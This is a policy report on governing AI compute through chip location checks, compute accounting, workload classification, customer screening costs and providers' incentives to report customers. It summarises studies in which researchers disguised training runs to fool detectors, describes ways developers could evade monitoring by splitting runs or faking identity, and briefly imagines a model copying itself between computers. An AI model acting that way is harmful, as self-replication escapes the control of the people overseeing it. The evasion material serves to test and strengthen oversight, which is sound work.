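A chip firm loses sight of its chips after the sale, as Heim and Egan (2023) noted in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Nvidia is now trying to find out at least where they are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company announced on 30 November that it would make the Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will use the tool to prove the identity and location of each chip, and BIS can use the records in its audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

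EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool relies partly on communication delays. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. Detours and busy equipment add delay, so the true distance is usually shorter. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, they can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

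In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory chip tracking "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia's own staff had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the idea, that they could do it. Nvidia's announcement largely settles whether tracking is feasible, although the company hasn't given a start date.

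Location checks would do little for an AI safety regulator. The tool isn't compulsory for American data centres and covers just over 100,000 chips, while OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even complete coverage would show only where the chips are. A regulator could use that to find large undeclared clusters, but would still have to ask someone else what the clusters were being used for.

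### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how much computing a customer has used. The basic formula is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days therefore takes

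10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips.

The provider knows the exact number of chips and hours. It can look up the peak speed, but it has to assume a utilisation rate or measure it with counters inside the chips. Different assumptions can change the estimate considerably. Heim and colleagues put the same run at around 60,000 H100s with 34% utilisation, whereas the formula gives about 38,000. The formula would give 60,000 only if each chip's peak speed were less than two thirds of the figure used here.

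A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits each number has. Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones (the usual ratio is two), according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A provider with only billing records could therefore misjudge the amount of computation by a factor of four. Regulators could avoid arguments about this by fixing the assumptions for each type of chip in advance. The totals would be less accurate, but every provider would calculate them the same way.

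A customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any one job. If a start-up has bought 5 × 10^25 operations, it can't have trained a model with 10^26 on that provider's chips. This limit is useless for the leading developers, because 1.7 million H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10^26 operations in less than two days, and most of that work may be answering users' requests or running small experiments. To find out whether any single model has crossed the threshold, the provider has to attribute the operations to particular jobs.

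### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations misses much of the frontier. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than that to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. As backslashN noted, the compute figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, which seems right. Even so, a provider required to report only runs above 10^26 operations would have had nothing to report about most of that year's Claude models.

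Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

With a threshold of 10^25, a customer would qualify by using about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, and many companies that aren't building frontier models rent that many. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The regulator's list would still be far shorter than a banking regulator's, but it would no longer be just a handful of names.

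Lowering the threshold once won't be enough, because the link between compute and capability keeps changing. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their models' improvement from other work, such as generating artificial training data or training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Rules often don't count the compute used for this work.

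Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for this use. Under its scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold files a notification, the model is then tested, and the results determine what the developer must do. This works tolerably even if the threshold is imprecise, as long as the only immediate consequence is the notification. Refusing service on the basis of the same threshold would be much harder to justify.

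### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means using technical readings to infer what kind of job a customer is running. Training a very large model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and they exchange data in regular patterns with little contact with the internet. A model answering the public has constant outside traffic, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

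In an early study in 2022, researchers used the MIT Supercloud dataset, which covers more than 3,000 jobs run on university computers, to build classifiers that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned against expecting the same results in a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. No one in the study had tried to hide what they were doing, either.

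Three studies from 2026 dealt with disguised jobs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 workloads on nine kinds of chip. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Training stands out because, after processing each piece of text, the chips have to work out how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computing as the processing itself. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text.

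Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool their own detector, for example by mixing training with the work of answering requests. After each round, they retrained it on the new tricks. In the last round, the evader could study how the detector worked, and some of its tricks got past the detector up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the detector reliably caught every trick in its training examples, but it caught other tricks of this kind only 43% to 87% of the time. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips. That is encouraging because frontier models are trained on many chips, but the largest of these jobs used eight, so the result may not hold for 30,000.

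In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200, the H100's successor, and took ten million readings a second. They tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect combined ordinary use of a model with occasional updates to a small add-on instead of the whole model. This method can adapt an existing model but is poorly suited to building a new one from scratch.

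Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from the electricity use of a whole building. In a large training run, the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Using simulated data, they tested eight ways to hide this pattern. The only one that worked was to make extreme changes to the amount of calculation in each cycle.

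| Study | Source of readings | Undisguised jobs | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips themselves | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated supply of a whole data centre | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms | At least 87% over a day |

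Disguises are also expensive. In small-scale tests, the best one that Kimpson and colleagues found required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If that held at the frontier, the run that needed 32,000 chips would need between 62,000 and 118,000 to finish in the same time. The customer would be harder to classify, but its bill would at least nearly double, and it couldn't hide that from the provider.

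These methods work better for a cloud provider watching a tenant than for a regulator watching an owner. A tenant normally doesn't control the software that collects the readings, but a company that owns its data centre does. It could forge readings or replay those from a permitted job, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp want an outside probe. To monitor Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, a regulator would need its own meters or tamper-proof chips.

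It could also audit the company's own logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job in chip-hours, and argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. But 6% of 1.7 million H100s is about 100,000 chips, enough for three runs of 10^26 operations every 90 days. Auditing to that standard would therefore show roughly how a developer divides its computing between research and customers, but couldn't rule out a hidden training run.

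### False alarms

An accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose providers run 10,000 large jobs in a year, of which 20 are reportable, and a test classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. Then

real cases flagged: 20 × 95% = 19

false alarms: 9,980 × 5% = 499.

Fewer than 4% of the 518 flagged jobs would be reportable. Even at the 3.06% false alarm rate in Rahman and Tajdari's study, there would be about 305 false alarms. The experience of banks shows what happens if the provider sends every flagged job to the regulator.

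Sorting the jobs by size first reduces false alarms. Suppose billing records show that only 200 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chips for long enough to be reportable, and that these include all 20 real cases. Applied to those 200 jobs, the same test flags 19 real cases and 9 false ones, and the provider's staff can call all 28 customers. The billing data are crude but reliable, and in this example they remove 490 of the 499 false alarms.

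Someone also has to decide how sensitive the test should be. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator would probably accept more false alarms to miss less, while a provider would want to avoid bothering lawful customers. If the law leaves this setting to the provider, two firms with the same software could report very different numbers of customers.

### Splitting a job

A developer that splits a training run to keep each provider's total below the threshold can use the providers one after another or all at once. To catch a developer that uses them one after another, Heim and colleagues would have each provider monitor the rate of use as well as the total. A customer that rents 32,000 chips for 45 days uses only half of 10^26 operations, but its rate of use would stand out because few other customers will rent chips on that scale.

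Splitting a training run across several providers makes it harder to detect, because each provider sees a smaller cluster. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. This used to be impractical over long distances. A model made of 500 billion 16-bit numbers is a terabyte of data, which takes 80 seconds to send over a fast connection of 100 gigabits a second. If the sites had to combine their copies after every training step, about once a second, the chips would be idle nearly all the time. If they need to do it only every ten minutes, the transfer takes up about an eighth of the time.

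Newer training methods let sites communicate less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make this kind of evasion much more feasible, but says it is uncertain whether anyone will try it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have spread training across continents for models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model in the example is 50 times that size. A provider might notice large, regular transfers to the same outside addresses, but it couldn't see what was happening at the other end.

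The same review describes a stronger objection from a critic named Mueller, who says AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling computing infrastructure in general. This goes too far for now, because splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Somebody still has to rent about 32,000 of them, and a handful of companies own most of the world's supply. A regulator that adds up the bills can find the run if it knows they all belong to the same customer. A determined evader would therefore concentrate on faking its identity, which is also the easiest layer to falsify.

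Heim and Egan suggest that providers could compare customers without exchanging lists by using a cryptographic technique called private set intersection. A provider would learn only whether a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. This would limit how much providers learned about each other's business, but it too depends on the customer using the same identity everywhere.

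### What the readings leave out

Even if the provider correctly works out who the customer is and that the customer trained a single model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it can't tell whether the model is meant to write software or design viruses, because the chips do the same kinds of multiplication in both cases. It also can't tell whether the developer has tested the model for safety, because a safety test mostly consists of putting questions to the model and recording the answers, which looks much like ordinary use. A dangerous ability would show up in the answers, which the provider doesn't read.

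Confidential computing might let a developer prove some of these facts without revealing its secrets. A safety test could work like this:

1. The developer loads its model and a test that the regulator has approved into a protected part of the chip, which the cloud provider can't read.
2. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and the model. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip firm built in.
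3. The test runs, and only the score leaves the protected area, along with the signed fingerprint.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved test.

With suitable hardware, a regulator can know that a model got a given score on a given test without anyone outside the company seeing the model. The H100 and some recent processors from AMD and Intel already have this hardware, but Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these uses in practice. One proposed method for proving what data a developer had trained on still required the developer to share some sensitive data with the checker.

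Even perfect confidential computing would prove only what happened inside the protected area. The developer could test one model and release another, unless someone checked that the models' fingerprints matched. It could also secretly train a second model elsewhere. The regulator would therefore also need compute accounting, which can at least show that some chip-hours are unexplained. The two methods can be used together because confidential computing hides the code but not the number of chips, the hours they run or the electricity they use. The regulator would also have to trust the chip firm to keep its keys safe, because anyone who stole them could forge a proof.

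### What each firm can stop

Researchers are working on hardware that would let a chip firm switch off chips it has already delivered. For now, a firm's influence over existing customers comes from their wish to buy more. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This pressure may change how a company behaves over months, but it can't stop a training run that has already started.

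A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account almost at once. But according to Heim and colleagues, it can't pick out a particular model, because that would mean looking at the customer's code or data. If a developer runs ten models on the same cluster, the provider can't tell which machines to turn off to stop one of them. A regulator could solve part of this problem by requiring developers to keep large training runs on separate clusters and identify those clusters to the provider.

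There seem to be no published figures on what a mistaken shutdown of a frontier developer would cost. For a training run, the damage should be mostly financial. Because machines often fail, developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. If 32,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, a day's interruption wastes about $1.5 million. The saved copies also limit what a justified shutdown can achieve, because the developer may be able to use them to resume training with another provider.

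Stopping a finished model does more harm than stopping one still in training, because it also cuts off everyone who relies on the model. Restoring access a day later does little to help a hospital or bank that needed the model during the outage.

A provider should therefore never cut off a customer just because a classifier flags it. In the example without sorting by size, that would mean stopping 499 lawful jobs to catch 19 others. There is usually time to ask first, because a run of 10^26 operations on 32,000 chips takes three months and the regulator loses little by spending a few days on questions. The exception is a model that is already causing damage, such as one that copies itself from computer to computer. Minutes might matter then, and the provider would have to shut down everything the customer was running unless the developer could quickly identify the right machines.

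## What would screening cost, and who would pay?

To screen customers, providers need staff to check them and keep records, and the regulator needs staff to read the information it receives. Customers have to wait for approval and disclose things they would rather keep private, and providers turn away some who have done nothing wrong. Official estimates mostly cover the providers' paperwork, which is the easiest cost to measure. A few days of delay could cost a frontier developer far more than the paperwork costs providers.

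### The official estimate

The most detailed official estimate came with the Commerce Department's draft rule on foreign cloud customers. The department estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year (Federal Register, 2024). The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many firms the rule would cover.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
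|---|---|---|
| Firms that have to do the work | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per firm per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of one check | $39 | $39 |
| Checks, per firm per year | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating written procedures, per firm per year | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Total per year | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

The low estimate starts from 25 core companies and assumes that a fifth of them already have suitable procedures. The high estimate adds firms that might resell cloud services. About 1,800 US companies count as telecommunications resellers, nearly all of them small, but the department had no data on how many sell computing services.

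Each check takes an operations manager 20 minutes, at $118 an hour including overheads. The total also includes managers' and lawyers' hours for learning the rule, writing procedures, certifying them every year and dealing with foreign resellers. It leaves out customers' time and resellers' costs. In both cases, firms would spend more on keeping their written procedures up to date than on the checks.

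The department estimated the government's own cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, each reviewed by two officials for ten hours at $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to $1,023,000, so either the total or one of the inputs is wrong. Even the higher figure covers only reading notifications, not inspecting providers or investigating what the notifications reveal.

### What the industry disputed

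Commerce received 522 comments on the draft, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized companies that run hosting, cloud and similar services, submitted one of the most detailed responses on cost. It thought almost every input was too low.

Its best argument was that a rule about foreigners would in practice mean checking every customer. The draft also defined cloud services so loosely that it might cover ordinary web hosting. There are nearly 200 million live websites, and 1,000 new accounts per firm would be a tiny fraction of that business.

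The coalition also objected that Commerce had left out the cost of rebuilding sign-up systems. Most providers collect only what they need to bill customers. To check identity documents, they would have to hire a verification company, connect its software to their own, and store sensitive records securely. One member estimated that this would take a smaller firm at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. Commerce had allowed $9,440 for developing a programme, based on 80 hours of a manager's time. The member has an interest in a high estimate, but $9,440 clearly wouldn't cover new software.

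The coalition was less convincing on the cost of each check. It cited a 2022 survey in which global banks reported that a customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. According to Banking Exchange, GAO found that the banks it studied spent $5 to $44 on due diligence for a new account, with an average of $15. The two results probably describe different kinds of customers, since reviewing a multinational takes much longer than opening a current account. Commerce's $39 figure looks reasonable for a small cloud customer but far too low for a frontier developer with a dozen investors.

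Estimates for the whole industry have been vaguer. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* reported experts' warnings that customer checks could cost cloud companies billions of dollars. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity official who runs an industry-backed nonprofit, pointed out that similar rules had cost the financial industry billions after 2001. He thought the security benefits might justify the expense if no cheaper method would work as well.

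BIS gave no cost figure when it announced its newest export rule, the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, so the rule has added little to the evidence on costs. Some costs will go well beyond paperwork. Morrison Foerster advised companies with several linked data centres to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A company that did this would be less able to move work to idle chips.

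### What banks pay

Banks offer better evidence because they have screened customers for decades. In a 2020 study of eleven banks, GAO estimated that each spent from about $14,000 to $21 million complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. Those costs ranged from 0.4% to 2.4% of operating expenses, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020). GAO chose banks that varied in size and location, so they aren't a statistical sample of the industry.

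The burden was heavier for small banks. GAO found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks, but less than 1% at each of the three largest (0.5% and 0.7% at two of them). Even a bank with few customers needs a full compliance programme, while a large bank spreads the cost over far more business. Costs also depended on an institution's procedures and customers, which is why they differed considerably between two large credit unions.

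On average, banks spent 29% of the money on checking customers' identities, 28% on reporting, 18% on training, testing and internal controls, and 17% on software and outside services. A compute provider with a few very large customers would spend little on reporting, because it would have few reports to file. It would spend mainly on expensive specialists who understand both company ownership and AI workloads.

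### A narrow scheme and a broad one

Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for a scheme aimed at AI safety, but a rough one isn't hard to make. The narrow scheme below covers 20 providers and the 200 customers above a high compute threshold. The broad scheme identifies every cloud customer. Numbers without a named source are assumptions.

For the narrow scheme, suppose that:

- each provider spends $1 million on setting up, the figure from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's member;
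- each provider then employs five compliance staff at $250,000 each including overheads, and spends $500,000 on software and $250,000 on an outside audit, which makes $2 million a year;
- each customer costs $20,000 a year to check, over four times the top of Fenergo's range, and spends $50,000 of its own staff time on answering questions;
- the regulator has 30 staff and spends about $650,000 per employee, the same as FinCEN in 2024.

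For the broad scheme, suppose that:

- all 1,837 firms in Commerce's high estimate spend $1 million on setting up and then $300,000 a year on staff and audits;
- they check 10 million customers in the first year and 2 million new ones in each later year, at Commerce's $39;
- each check takes $25 worth of the customer's time;
- the regulator has 90 staff, at the same cost per employee.

| Cost in millions of dollars | Narrow, first year | Narrow, later years | Broad, first year | Broad, later years |
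|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 20 | 0 | 1,837 | 0 |
| Providers' staff, software and audits | 40 | 40 | 551 | 551 |
| Checking customers | 4 | 4 | 390 | 78 |
| Customers' time | 10 | 10 | 250 | 50 |
| Regulator | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 94 | 74 | 3,088 | 739 |

For comparison, renting 32,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour, enough for a training run of about 10^26 operations, costs

32,000 × 24 hours × 90 days × $2 ≈ $138 million.

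The narrow scheme would therefore cost about half as much per year as one such training run. Split among 200 customers, that is $370,000 each, or about 0.3% of the price of the run. The broad scheme would cost as much as 22 training runs in its first year and about five in each later year. Experts who warned that screening would cost billions were probably right about a scheme like the broad one.

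The conclusion would hold even if the narrow estimate were much too low. Suppose each provider had operating expenses of $10 billion and spent 0.5% of them on compliance, as one of the largest banks GAO studied did. Each provider would then spend $50 million instead of $2 million, and the scheme would cost a little over $1 billion a year. Each customer's share would be $5.2 million, or just under 4% of the price of a run. Developers would notice the expense, but it would not stop a leading one from training a model. The cost is also unlikely to be this high, because a bank of that size has to watch millions of accounts.

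The comparison would change more if the threshold were lowered to 10^25 operations, the level Anthropic has recommended. A training run of that size costs about $14 million, and $370,000 would be 2.7% of that. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because a lower threshold would cover more customers, who would share the fixed costs.

The broad scheme looks worst for small customers. It costs $74 per customer in a normal year, which is nearly a third of the $240 a year that someone renting a small server for $20 a month spends. Almost none of these customers could train a frontier model. A government might still want to identify them to catch hackers, but that benefit shouldn't count in favour of an AI safety scheme.

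### Delay

The table leaves out the cost of waiting, which could be the largest cost. A customer that has reserved 32,000 chips pays about $1.5 million a day for them, whether or not it can use them. If all 200 customers had reserved that many and each lost one day, the idle chips would cost $307 million, four times as much as everything else in the narrow scheme. A 31-day review, the shortest in the range that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited, would cost one customer $48 million in idle chips.

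Most of this cost is avoidable. Large customers negotiate for weeks or months before they get any chips, and the provider can use that time to check the customers' owners. Later checks can go ahead while the customer keeps working. The law could also set a deadline, after which the customer may start unless the provider or the regulator has raised a specific objection. The risk is that an understaffed regulator would let cases through unread, but hiring a few more officials is much cheaper than keeping customers waiting at $1.5 million a day.

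Customers who need chips at short notice are harder to accommodate. A start-up may find that an experiment works and want ten times as many chips the next week. The provider could give a known customer provisional access up to some limit and finish the extra checks afterwards, as long as it could still cut off access.

### Disclosure

Some customers would object more to disclosing their owners than to paying for screening. Cloud providers rarely ask who owns a company, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, and private companies often treat their investors' names as confidential. The draft rule would also have required customers to tell the provider whenever their owners changed. A start-up that raises money every year would have had to report its new investors each time, possibly before announcing them publicly.

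Questions about AI work are even more sensitive, because providers would have to ask their customers for the answers, and several large providers develop competing models. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and other trade groups suggested that Commerce limit the reports on AI training to customers from countries of concern. That would have spared most foreign customers, but it wouldn't suit an AI safety regulator, which is mainly interested in domestic developers.

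Stored records create a further risk. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that large collections of customer data would attract hackers and government demands to hand the data over. People living under repressive governments are most at risk, and some rely on American services because they can use them anonymously. In the narrow scheme, this danger mostly disappears because the customers are 200 companies, but a file describing a developer's next training run would still interest competitors and foreign spies. The safest approach is to collect little. A provider needs to know the size and dates of a run to check it against a notification, but not the model's design.

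### Lawful customers turned away

A provider may refuse a customer if the check costs more than the profit from serving them. Banks call this de-risking when they do it to whole groups of customers. Suppose a student wants to rent eight H100s for a week. At $2 an hour each, the provider earns $2,688, of which perhaps 20%, or about $540, is profit. A $39 check would leave most of that profit and a $500 check would take nearly all of it. A $4,500 check would far exceed it, giving the provider a reason to refuse the student.

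Banks on the US border with Mexico show how common such refusals can become. Businesses there look risky because they handle a lot of cash and send money abroad. In 2016, branches in the region filed two and a half times as many suspicious activity reports as branches in other high-risk counties. GAO estimated from a survey that 80% of banks in the region (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018) reported that this risk was also more likely to influence decisions to close branches there. The 80% figure counts a bank that had closed one account the same as a bank that had closed hundreds. Some of the customers who lost accounts were presumably launderers, and the survey can't show how many were innocent.

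The pattern extends well beyond one border. When the World Bank surveyed banking authorities in 2015, about half reported a decline in correspondent banking, the service by which large banks make international payments for smaller foreign ones. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking listed small money-transfer firms and charities that work abroad among the customers most affected, and concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. These customers bring in little money and take a lot of checking, so a bank can lose money on them even if it thinks they are honest.

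Unclear rules make refusals more likely. In 2019, GAO found that some federal bank examiners weren't sure how much checking to expect when a bank served money-transfer firms. The bank then can't know how much is enough, and closing the account is the only response that no examiner will criticise. BIS's vague call for "robust" checks on Chinese ownership could have the same effect.

Requiring companies to screen people can also lead to discrimination. In 1986 Congress made it illegal to knowingly hire people without permission to work in the United States, and required employers to inspect every new worker's documents. The same law banned discrimination against lawful workers. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, estimated from a survey that 10% of employers had begun to discriminate by national origin because of the law. Some avoided applicants with a foreign accent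 or appearance, while others checked only those applicants' documents. A further 9% had begun to discriminate by citizenship, for example by hiring only people born in the United States.

Employers reported these practices themselves, so the true numbers may have been higher. The law may not have caused all of them, because some employers may have blamed it for prejudices they already had. Still, checking documents cost each employer very little, and employers discriminated because they feared a penalty and used foreignness as an easy sign of risk. Cheap checks at chip firms and cloud providers therefore won't protect lawful customers if the penalty for accepting the wrong one is high.

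Under current export rules, the AI customers most exposed to screening are companies with Chinese founders, staff or minority investors, even if they are based in California or Singapore and need no licence. Start-ups with complicated ownership come next, because venture funds often won't name their own investors. University groups abroad are also at risk, since they rent modest amounts of computing and may lack a legal department to answer questions. Many of them can use advanced chips only through an American cloud.

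A narrow AI safety scheme should cause fewer refusals. At a 20% margin, a provider makes about $28 million on a $138 million order, so it won't turn the customer away to save $20,000 on a check. It might refuse the order if it faced unlimited liability for the customer's model, which is one more reason to prefer fixed duties with modest fines. The law could also require providers to give a written reason for a refusal and let the customer appeal to the regulator. Banks usually can't explain their refusals because their reports are secret, but a provider that refuses a customer for missing paperwork has no need for secrecy.

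### Who bears the cost in the end?

None of the banks in GAO's study charged customers a separate fee to recover compliance costs, but shareholders didn't necessarily pay them. Banks can also raise other charges, pay less interest on deposits or close branches, and it is hard to trace which of these they did.

Whether a cloud provider can pass screening costs on to its customers depends on its competitors and on the kind of cost. If every provider has to spend $20,000 to check a large customer, all of them can add that amount to the bill without losing business to each other. Fixed costs are harder for small providers to pass on. If two providers each spend $2 million a year on compliance staff, software and audits, that is 0.004% of revenue for one with sales of $50 billion and 4% for one with sales of $50 million. The large provider hardly needs to raise its prices, so the small one can't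 raise its own by 4% without losing customers. It has to accept lower profits or leave the market.

Fixed costs therefore favour the largest clouds, as they favour the largest banks. Large clouds also have lawyers, security teams and business customers who expect paperwork, but they still aren't keen on screening. Amazon's security chief co-led a report for the White House which argued that identity checks would do more harm than good and could benefit Chinese providers, according to The Record. That report was about checking ordinary accounts, of which Amazon has a great many, to stop hackers.

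Commerce decided against exempting small firms from the 2024 draft because attackers could have moved to them. It offered to exempt providers that ran an approved anti-abuse programme, but such programmes are also expensive, so large firms would have qualified more easily.

An AI safety regulator can be more generous, because a small provider doesn't have enough chips to train a frontier model. A company with 5,000 H100s would need all of them for about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. The law could exempt providers below a certain total capacity and lose very little, at least until developers get better at splitting a run across many small clouds. At a threshold of 10^25, the same company could complete a run in two months, so the exemption would have to be limited to much smaller providers.

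Sharing the work would help the providers that remain. If each of the 200 customers used three clouds, the clouds would do 600 checks, costing $12 million rather than the $4 million in the table. The regulator could instead check each customer's ownership once and issue a certificate that every provider accepts. A small cloud would then need fewer investigators, and a customer would disclose its owners to one public office rather than to three companies that might compete with it.

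Whether screening would drive customers abroad depends heavily on the type of scheme. Akin Gump reported that some commenters expected honest AI developers to leave American clouds to avoid identity checks. A web designer can change hosts in an afternoon, and might do so to avoid uploading a passport. A developer that needs 32,000 advanced chips has few alternatives, since five American companies own most of the world's supply. It is unlikely to move to save 0.3%, but it might move to protect its secrecy or avoid a month's delay.

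Governments could also decide who pays by imposing a levy on large customers. If 200 customers each spent $138 million a year on computing above the threshold, a levy of about 0.3% would cover the regulator, the customers' checks and the providers' fixed costs. Small clouds could then recover their compliance spending, and small customers would pay nothing. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI pay no rent for the chips they own, so the levy would have to apply to chip-hours rather than bills. Otherwise it would give developers another small reason to buy their own data centres.

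## Would firms report the customers who pay them?

Screening a customer may cost a provider $20,000, but the provider could also lose the customer's business if it acts on what it finds. Tuch counts gatekeepers' financial dependence on their clients among the known flaws of gatekeeper liability, and notes that strong bonds with a client can lead a gatekeeper to go along with the client's wrongdoing.

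### When silence pays

Take a firm that cares only about profit. It will keep quiet and keep serving a customer who breaks the rules when

profit from the customer > chance of being caught × penalty.

On a large sale, US export law caps the civil fine at twice the sale's value. Suppose a chip firm makes an unlawful sale of $100 million at a 60% margin, which is close to Nvidia's operating margin in the year to January 2025. It earns $60 million and risks a fine of $200 million, so the fine deters it only if the chance of being caught is above

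$60 million ÷ $200 million = 30%.

The expected fine outweighs the profit from a sale once the chance of being caught exceeds half the profit margin. This threshold is the same for a sale of any size, because the profit and the fine both grow in proportion to the sale. For a cloud provider with a 20% margin, the threshold is only 10%.

Fines can be well below the cap. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of disk drives, when the cap would have been $2.2 billion. BIS defended the amount as more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on those sales. But a fine of twice the profit deters only a firm that expects to be caught at least half the time.

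The table repeats the calculation for other situations. The $138 million order is for a training run of about 10^26 operations, and $10 million is SB 1047's maximum penalty for a series of related violations.

| Situation | Profit lost by acting | Fine if caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful $100 million chip sale, maximum fine | $60 million | $200 million | 30% |
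| Same sale, fine of twice the profit | $60 million | $120 million | 50% |
| Same sale, but the customer also buys $400 million of chips lawfully and would leave | $300 million | $200 million | No chance is high enough |
| Cloud provider would lose a $138 million order | $28 million | $10 million | No chance is high enough |
| Same order, but every provider must file the report and there is a 1% chance the customer leaves over it | $0.28 million | $10 million | 3% |

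The third row is the most worrying for a regulator, because reporting wouldn't be profitable even if the regulator were certain to detect the unlawful sale. Export fines depend on the value of that sale, but a firm that reports a large customer may lose all of that customer's business, including the lawful part.

The last row is more encouraging. When the law requires every provider to report any customer who passes a threshold, a report doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the customer can't avoid it by switching providers. The provider gains little by staying silent, so a modest fine can be enough to make it report. Providers have more reason to stay silent when a report is based on suspicion, because they choose whether to make it and the customer may find out.

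Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a firm is to be caught, but for chip exports the chance has probably been low. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. BIS then had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

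### What else a firm can lose

Besides fines, wilful violations carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, and BIS can bar a company from exporting at all. Suppose the chip firm with the $100 million sale has a 10% chance of being caught. To be deterred, it must expect to lose $600 million if caught, which is $400 million more than the maximum fine. Nvidia's operating profit in the year to January 2025 was about $81 billion, so a 0.5% chance of losing a year's profit once caught would account for the extra $400 million.

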